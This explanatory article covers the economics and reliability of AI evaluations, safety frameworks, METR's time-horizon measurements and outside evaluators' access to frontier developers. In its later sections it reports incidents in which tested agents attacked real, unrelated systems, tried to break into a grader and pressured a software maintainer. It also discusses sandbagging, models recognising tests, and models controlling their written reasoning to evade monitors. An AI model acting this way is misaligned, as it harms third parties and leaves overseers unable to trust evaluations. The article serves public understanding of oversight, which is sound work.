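Experts who grade the work of AI models bill $60 to $200 an hour, according to Sacra. If a seller paid those rates for 300 professional tasks, each taking eight hours to write and two hours for a second expert to check, the 3,000 hours of work would cost between $180,000 and $600,000. The problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier took weeks each.

Grading can cost as much as writing the test. If the seller tests ten models on all 300 tasks with five attempts each, it has 15,000 answers to grade. An expert who needs ten minutes for each would spend 2,500 hours, at a cost of $150,000 to $500,000, and would have to do it again when ten new models appeared. Automatic graders are appealing for this reason, and Vals uses them even for long documents. A language model that applies a written marking scheme costs far less per answer, although somebody still has to compare its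 marks with an expert's.

Running the models costs money as well. GPT-6 Astra's single pass through the Erdős problems cost about $20,000. At that rate, five passes by each of six models would cost $600,000. Other models may be cheaper, and few tests require so much work per problem, but computing is a real expense even for sellers of easier tests. Roof and Drew reported that Arena would spend part of its January funding on computing power to run its customers' models.

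High costs encourage testers to use fewer tasks and fewer attempts. For a benchmark that it runs once, Vals reports a standard error, a measure of how much a score would typically vary if the test had contained other tasks of the same kind:

SE = *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the task scores and *n* is the number of tasks. A model that passes 70% of 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Halving that takes 800 tasks, and writing and running them costs about four times as much. Vals warns that these error bars leave out the variation in a model's answers from one run to the next, and it repeats only some of its benchmarks, such as one on case law. The cheapest way to run an agent test therefore produces no evidence about consistency.

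### When the tested company pays

Krishnan defends charging the companies Vals tests by comparing Vals to the College Board. Students pay the College Board to sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam, and universities trust the results. The comparison is partly fair. In both cases, one party pays and another relies on the score, and the examiner goes out of business if the score stops meaning anything. Exam boards also supply practice questions and keep the real ones secret, as Vals does.

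The College Board has more than a million customers a year, so it loses almost nothing if it offends one. A company that tests leading AI models has perhaps a dozen potential large customers, and if it has five of equal size, losing one would cut its income by a fifth. Design Arena, a leaderboard for visual work, depends on a small number of large business customers, according to Sacra. It had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, but their votes produce data rather than revenue. An employee there can feel pressure to please a customer without falsifying anything, for example when deciding whether a borderline answer counts or whether a benchmark that embarrasses the customer is ready to publish.

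A developer also chooses which results go into a launch announcement, while a student usually can't choose which exam a university will look at. If three honest evaluators test a model and the developer quotes only the highest score, luck inflates that score, as it does when a developer picks the highest-scoring of several versions.

Li and colleagues compare Vals with Moody's and S&P, the credit-rating agencies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They mean it as praise, since markets in which sellers know more than buyers need an independent evaluator. But the agencies are also the standard warning about this business model, in which the seller pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that assembled mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them and could go to another agency if they disliked the result. The agencies gave many of these securities their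 top rating, and many of those later collapsed. Flawed models of the housing market also contributed to the bad ratings. Nobody has shown that a payment changed an AI benchmark result, but AI evaluators have not been in business long enough for their record to be reassuring.

Charging the readers would remove the conflict, but once a score is public, anyone can use it without paying. Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors and began charging borrowers around 1970. Vals sells to both AI developers and companies that use their models. Krishnan writes that some of the largest corporate users of AI rely on Vals to choose models. These companies would want accurate scores even when the developers did not. The larger their share of Vals's income, the weaker the conflict, but the announcement does not give a breakdown of that income. A few nonprofit evaluators avoid the problem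 by refusing payment from developers.

Arena's income can grow along with the bias in its results, because customers pay by use and testing more versions gives a developer more scores from which to pick the best. The company, then called LMArena, defended letting any developer test as many public and private versions as capacity allows. Its April 2026 rules require a developer to confirm in writing that the version it tested before launch is identical to the one it releases (Arena, 2026). If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The rule addresses the trick Meta used with Llama 4 Maverick, but a developer can still test 20 versions and release the one that scores best.

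With its October funding, Arena also began to rank models for alignment, which here covers faults such as taking unauthorised actions and claiming to have finished work that is not done. Several models from OpenAI, an Arena customer, lead the preliminary ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable are sixth and ninth. OpenAI's models may simply behave better on this test, and Arena has an interest in keeping its ranking credible. But readers have to take a ranking of honesty more on trust than a ranking of writing style, which they can check by using the models for an afternoon.

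Payment rules can reduce conflicts of interest but not end them. Outside evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independence that cover result-based pay and the withdrawal of evaluators with a personal stake. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes California's struggle with such conflicts as it writes rules for companies that audit AI systems on behalf of their makers.

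### A simulated market

Sellers present private test sets as the cure for unreliable scores. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), working mostly at Stanford University, used a computer simulation to examine what happens to a whole market when benchmarks become private. No real developers or customers took part, and the researchers offer the results as hypotheses for others to test.

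The simulated market has six AI developers, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In the main version, a language model decides for the developers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules govern the customers and the news. Each run lasts 40 rounds of about a month each. Developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, and the evaluator publishes scores. Accidents happen, customers switch suppliers, and money flows to the developers that look successful. In one run, the market leader lost 36 percentage points of market share in one round after a critical incident.

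Every developer's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. A benchmark's score is a weighted average of these plus some random error, and the developer's published score is its best so far. A customer's satisfaction is also a weighted average of the abilities, but with weights that reflect what that customer needs. The researchers then compare each benchmark with the customers whose needs resemble it most:

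gap = published score − satisfaction of matching customers

A positive gap means the benchmark overstates what customers get. Gaps arise because the 13 benchmarks together give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do. Developers base their investments on the scores.

When the simulated evaluator makes a benchmark private, its hidden tasks weight the abilities somewhat differently from the public description. The effect on scores depends on which abilities the developers' models are strong in. In an invented example, models score 0.7 for reasoning and coding, and 0.4 for knowledge and communication. A medical benchmark that is publicly 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning gives them 0.505, and an even split in the hidden version raises that to 0.55. A coding benchmark that is publicly 65% coding and 35% communication gives them 0.595, and an even split lowers that to 0.55. If user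 satisfaction stays at 0.45 in both cases, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 0.055 to 0.10 for the medical benchmark and shrinks from 0.145 to 0.10 for the coding benchmark.

Switching from all public to all private benchmarks narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 and widened it on three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs controlled by a language model. When simple rules replaced the language model, the gap narrowed on nine.

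When the researchers kept the results private without changing the weights, each benchmark's gap was about as likely to widen as to narrow. Secrecy therefore has no effect on its own in this simulation. The effect comes from the change in weights, which represents several things, including memorised answers and training on similar tasks. The researchers chose the weights, the direction of the changes and the customers' needs by hand. When they added a benchmark of expert knowledge to the opening set, the medical and legal gaps no longer widened in the rule-based version. Measuring satisfaction only among customers who care most about safety reversed the result on four benchmarks. The count of ten against three therefore depends on the set-up, and is little evidence of how many real private benchmarks are misleading.

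The mechanism is more believable than the count. A hidden test can drift from its description without outsiders seeing it. A bank that follows a private legal benchmark should ask for evidence that the hidden tasks require the same mix of skills as the published samples. Vals's comparison of its licensed set with its test suite is roughly this kind of evidence, while a seller that publishes only a score provides none.

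Dave and colleagues also tried out paid testing, in which developers paid for each submission, could choose their best result and got early access. The comparison was small, and its rule-based and language-model versions gave opposite predictions about whether market concentration would rise or fall. Real data could provide better evidence. If paying developers' models disappoint customers more often than equally high-scoring models from developers that do not pay, the analogy with credit ratings will be hard to dismiss.

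## How safety decisions came to depend on test results

AI developers use tests to compare models and to judge whether a new one is too dangerous to release, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Since 2023, the leading developers have been publishing policies, called safety frameworks, that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

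### From a threat to a decision

The developer first identifies a threat, such as a person with little training using a model to make a weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

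No company can test for that directly, so the developer looks for tasks that a model with the ability would pass. Written questions about laboratory work are the cheapest to run. The forum also describes a more realistic test, in which novices simulate a core sequence of steps in an attack, some with the model and some without. Researchers then measure how much the model raises their success rate.

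The developer then tries hard to make the model succeed, a process evaluators call elicitation. It gives the model good tools and many attempts. It may also test a version that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because an attacker could find a way around the refusals. Depending on how the results compare with the threshold, the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards, adds stronger ones (such as filters on dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model), or holds the model back.

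Test results rarely settle that last step. Suppose 20 novices work with the model and 20 without, and six succeed in the first group against two in the second. Success was three times as common with the model, but the difference of 20 points has a margin of error of about 24 points either way, so the model may have given no help at all or a great deal. Cutting the margin to ten points would take about 115 people in each group. Few developers will wait for a trial of that size, so somebody at the company has to decide how to interpret the smaller one.

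### From promises to stop to risk reports

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and committed Anthropic to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods). It aimed to design the tests to give warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to become dangerous. Because this sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model just short of the warning point would be tested again before it became dangerous.

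OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. OpenAI's April 2025 revision rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. Both thresholds apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version also covers harmful manipulation of people and models that might undermine human control.

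The thresholds first changed a major release in 2025. In May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards of its third level because it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology for much the same reason. Both companies had set out to detect dangerous abilities, but in these cases they acted without having confirmed one.

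The promises have become weaker. OpenAI's 2025 revision lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to stop even if others did not, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That argument has some merit, but if every developer accepts it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi, the August 2026 report covers misaligned behaviour by models in high-stakes settings, AI that takes over AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

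### Why "cannot" is harder to show than "can"

One success proves that a model can do something, but failures can show only that success is rare. Just as the heating company's 90 attempts without an error could not rule out occasional mistakes, 100 failed attempts at a dangerous task are consistent with a true success rate of 3%. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attacker works under the same conditions as the tester, but a determined attacker would have months to build a better harness.

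A model may also fail a test on purpose. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests models for dangerous abilities, checked for this before OpenAI released GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR had another AI review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Such a review works only if a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to reveal anything that might make the results misleading.

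Developers avoid part of the difficulty by testing models on something easier than the dangerous act. If every model that could guide a novice through making a weapon could also answer textbook questions about the procedure, then a model that fails the questions could not guide the novice. But a model that passes may still be unable to help the novice, who needs someone to notice when a step goes wrong.

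Tests meant to rule out a danger provide evidence of safety only while models fail them. Once a model passes them all, its developer can write harder tests, run slow and expensive trials with people, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold and add safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. The last option is sensible, but the developer still needs a test that its models fail in order to rule out the next threshold.

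### The sixteen-hour ceiling

The same thing has happened to METR's best-known measurement, which bears on whether models could carry out long projects without people. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on every task six times and fits a curve to the results:

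P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a two-hour horizon refers to how long people need for a task, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people without background knowledge of the project, so "two hours" means two hours of work for a new freelancer, not an experienced employee. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade them.

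The horizons have grown enormously. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates up to February 2026, and METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
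| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The last estimate is a minimum because METR had run out of tasks that were hard enough. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 take people eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026). Locating the horizon requires tasks that the agent mostly fails. If an agent still passes 60% of 16-hour tasks, the formula gives a horizon of 24 hours when β is 1 and 36 hours when β is 0.5. If it passes 70%, the horizons are 37 and 87 hours. Beyond the longest tasks, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and METR now labels all estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

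In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues that people have made too much of this, because the suite is exhausted only at 50% success and has plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. The formula supports his point. With β at 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon passes 80% of tasks that take four hours and 95% of those that take about 50 minutes. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% ones, because those would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

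His objection makes sense for an employer who wants dependable work. It matters less for a safety decision, because an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need to succeed 95% of the time. A developer should worry long before an agent can complete a dangerous project on half of its attempts.

Other critics question what the unit means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of the trend therefore partly reflects an easy stretch. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show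 much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is widening. METR has always described its tasks as cleaner than real jobs, and it found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

METR can add longer tasks, but these soon become too easy as models improve. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, tasks ten times as long would stay hard enough for about 13 months (log₂10 × 4). Timing three people on one 160-hour task would take 480 hours of skilled work.

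### What can still be measured

METR extended its suite in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports tests of public models on work relevant to AI research and concludes that their abilities are getting harder to measure. The new tasks include much longer ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are far from saturated, but experts have to grade them, so METR cannot run them a thousand times as it does with programming tasks.

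OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no tasks. Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(actual next token)

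A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. A loss of 0.99 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% on a geometric average, and a loss of 0.8 means about 45%. Pachocki argues that benchmarks become less informative over time while loss stays informative, and that developers could agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

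Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve but argued that loss has drawbacks as a limit, chiefly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing it. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the figures for OpenAI's models are:

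| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that developers could game such a limit, or respond to it by relying more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score.

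Kaplan would combine several measures: benchmarks taken after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the company, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. The benchmarks have the problem Pachocki wanted to escape, since an index made of saturated tests saturates too. Several of the other measures are records of what a company does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, also tracks how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

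Anthropic's threshold for automated research already depends on evidence of this kind. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company set the threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic judged in its August risk report that its models had not reached the threshold. In November, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that progress was running at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.3 to three times. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. METR's range includes the threshold, so the data don't firmly support either judgment, and the decision about extra security depends on who has the burden of proof.

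### When tests reached real systems

Developers test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by letting it attack practice systems. In several such tests during 2026, models acted against real systems. The case that most alarmed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and also tried to break into the grader. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei believes that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

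Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

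In July, during an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and put pressure on the person who maintained it. The institute, which says no harm resulted, replayed the scenario to find out why and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A mistaken belief that everything was pretend therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

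Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also described the situation as a test more often, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it treats as real and in none of the runs it treats as a test. If it treats 80% of evaluation runs as tests, evaluators see misbehaviour in 2% of runs. If its successor behaves the same way but treats 95% of evaluation runs as tests, they see it in 0.5%. The measured rate falls by three-quarters with no change for the people who use the model.

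The same uncertainty applies to scores that developers publish. Kaplan reported automated misalignment scores that fall as Anthropic's models get larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, but cautioned that the models' growing awareness of evaluations makes the scores harder to interpret. The trend may still be real, but a low score from a model that often recognises tests is weaker evidence than the same score from one that rarely does.

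Testers can make scenarios more realistic so that models have less reason to suspect a test, but the most realistic cybersecurity test has real connections, and the incidents showed the risk of that. Testers can also read a model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, as METR did with GPT-5, but this method is becoming less dependable. Kaplan concedes that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes when told to. He still expects monitors that grow along with the models to catch specific misconduct such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

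### Slowing down so that tests can catch up

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published in September 2026, gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI. One was the Hugging Face incident. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, so new models might arrive faster than people could learn to understand and control them. Amodei wrote that he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, which would have left researchers little to study during the extra time. By 2026, he argued, they would have plenty to study.

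Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators access similar to employees', that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

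People outside the laboratories were less receptive. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times saw an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Some readers thought the essay was marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing, and others thought only a complete stop would be enough.

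On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. It had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research to make later models more capable, though safety research was exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It accepts that the company did postpone something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its listing documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

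Safety frameworks in general are open to the objection that the company that wants to sell the model also writes the threshold, picks the tests, judges the results and can revise the policy afterwards. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not game. The post also argues that the leading developers already test their models before release, so a rule that requires testing changes little unless a bad result has consequences.

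Amodei does not really dispute this, writing in the November essay that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that require risk assessments, audits and speed limits, and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on them. Amodei also defends self-imposed rules as a way to put pressure on rivals. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest. Practices such as publishing risk reports could plausibly spread this way, but long delays are much less likely to, because they cost revenue and give rivals time to catch up.

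On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and those models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

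Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, much as Musk had suggested. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased model can still write the company's code and help train its successor. The only limit Anthropic has announced on using a model to help train its successor is a two-week delay.

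## Outside evaluators and the access they get

Anyone can pay to use a public model and test it, but a company that keeps its strongest models to itself also decides who may test them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

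### Why the developer's word is not enough

A developer can publish accurate results and still give outsiders the wrong impression. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR did not call the claim false, but a reader without the unpublished material would have had trouble reaching METR's judgment. METR later compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and found that the public one understated how much the company's progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

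A company's report on its own AI system can mislead even if every number in it is accurate, because the people who write it share the company's assumptions and choose which evidence to include. Outside evaluators can correct for this, but only under certain conditions.

To test for a dangerous ability, an evaluator needs the model without its safeguards. Suppose an evaluator asks the public version 200 questions about making a toxin, and it refuses 190 and answers eight of the other ten correctly. The evaluator would then know that the safeguards stop 95% of such questions, but not how many the model would answer correctly for someone who got around them. A version without safeguards might answer 160 correctly.

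Evaluators also need time, partly because they often discover what is missing only after they start. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six days there over three visits, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

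Evaluators need internal data to learn what the developer rewarded in training, what its monitors flagged or how capable its unreleased models are. Tests of a finished model do not reveal these things.

An evaluator without the freedom to publish may be unable to tell anyone what it finds. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to its report carried by The Indian Express. If a developer can hold back unfavourable reports, favourable ones also lose much of their value, because readers cannot know what else the evaluator wrote.

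An evaluator should have no stake in the result, but commercial testing paid for by developers often doesn't meet that condition. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as the first outside firm to evaluate it from the inside. Anthropic pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Faculty may well do honest work, but a harsh report could cost its parent company far more than the evaluation fee.

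### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows what an outsider can do when most of these conditions hold but the freedom to publish is limited. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

METR worked on this from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, who quotes the report at length, the information Anthropic provided included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, staff surveys, and the amount of code that people and agents had written. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, although the agreed scope left out particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently and spent a lot of time collecting and analysing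 data for it. METR got most of what it asked for but had to rely on Anthropic's staff to find much of it.

To measure progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It divided the rate at which the index had risen since October 2025 by the rate before then:

acceleration = (rise per year since October 2025) / (rise per year before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, meaning Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR used this result and evidence it could not publish to estimate that the overall pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

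METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Suppose AI speeds up 55% of the work of building a better model twelvefold, but does nothing for the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The work then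 takes

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the time it took before, so the company moves only twice as fast.

METR also gave reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement on messier work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% faster than its measured pace in those years, the acceleration would be about 1.6 instead of 1.9. But the estimate will soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further.

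### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions, disclose that redactions existed, and say whether its findings depended on them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, worsening the risks that worried METR. The second reason is serious, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help others do the same. But a company that cared only about profits would redact the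 same passages, so readers cannot tell how much each reason counted.

Readers can check part of the argument against the scores of released models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at those scores could reasonably see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on several unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, but nobody outside the company can test those models.

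METR also saw no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident of this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times. This may be its most important finding for forecasting the next year, but it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

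One remedy is for Congress to subpoena the full report from Anthropic, a suggestion thezvi endorses. Legislators could then check the evidence, and the roadmap would not become public as long as they kept the report secret.

METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would begin assessing whole companies instead of single models. The first result was its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

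### Unpaid, but not fully independent

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. But AI companies do give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they bill for model use. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

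The evaluator could probably pay for the tokens itself. It could not buy access to an unreleased model or a company's training records, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse to provide them next time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

After visiting OpenAI, METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to the company's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

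METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice and kept its access. The November assessment was also awkward for the company, because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown. However, investors may have liked the finding that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast, which came two weeks before the stock market listing. Full independence would require a right of access that the company could not withdraw.

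### Evaluators with desks

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access. These "embedded evaluators", as the industry calls them, are to work inside the company. Amodei also wanted them to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later.

The negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. By 8 October, its talks with some evaluators had progressed.

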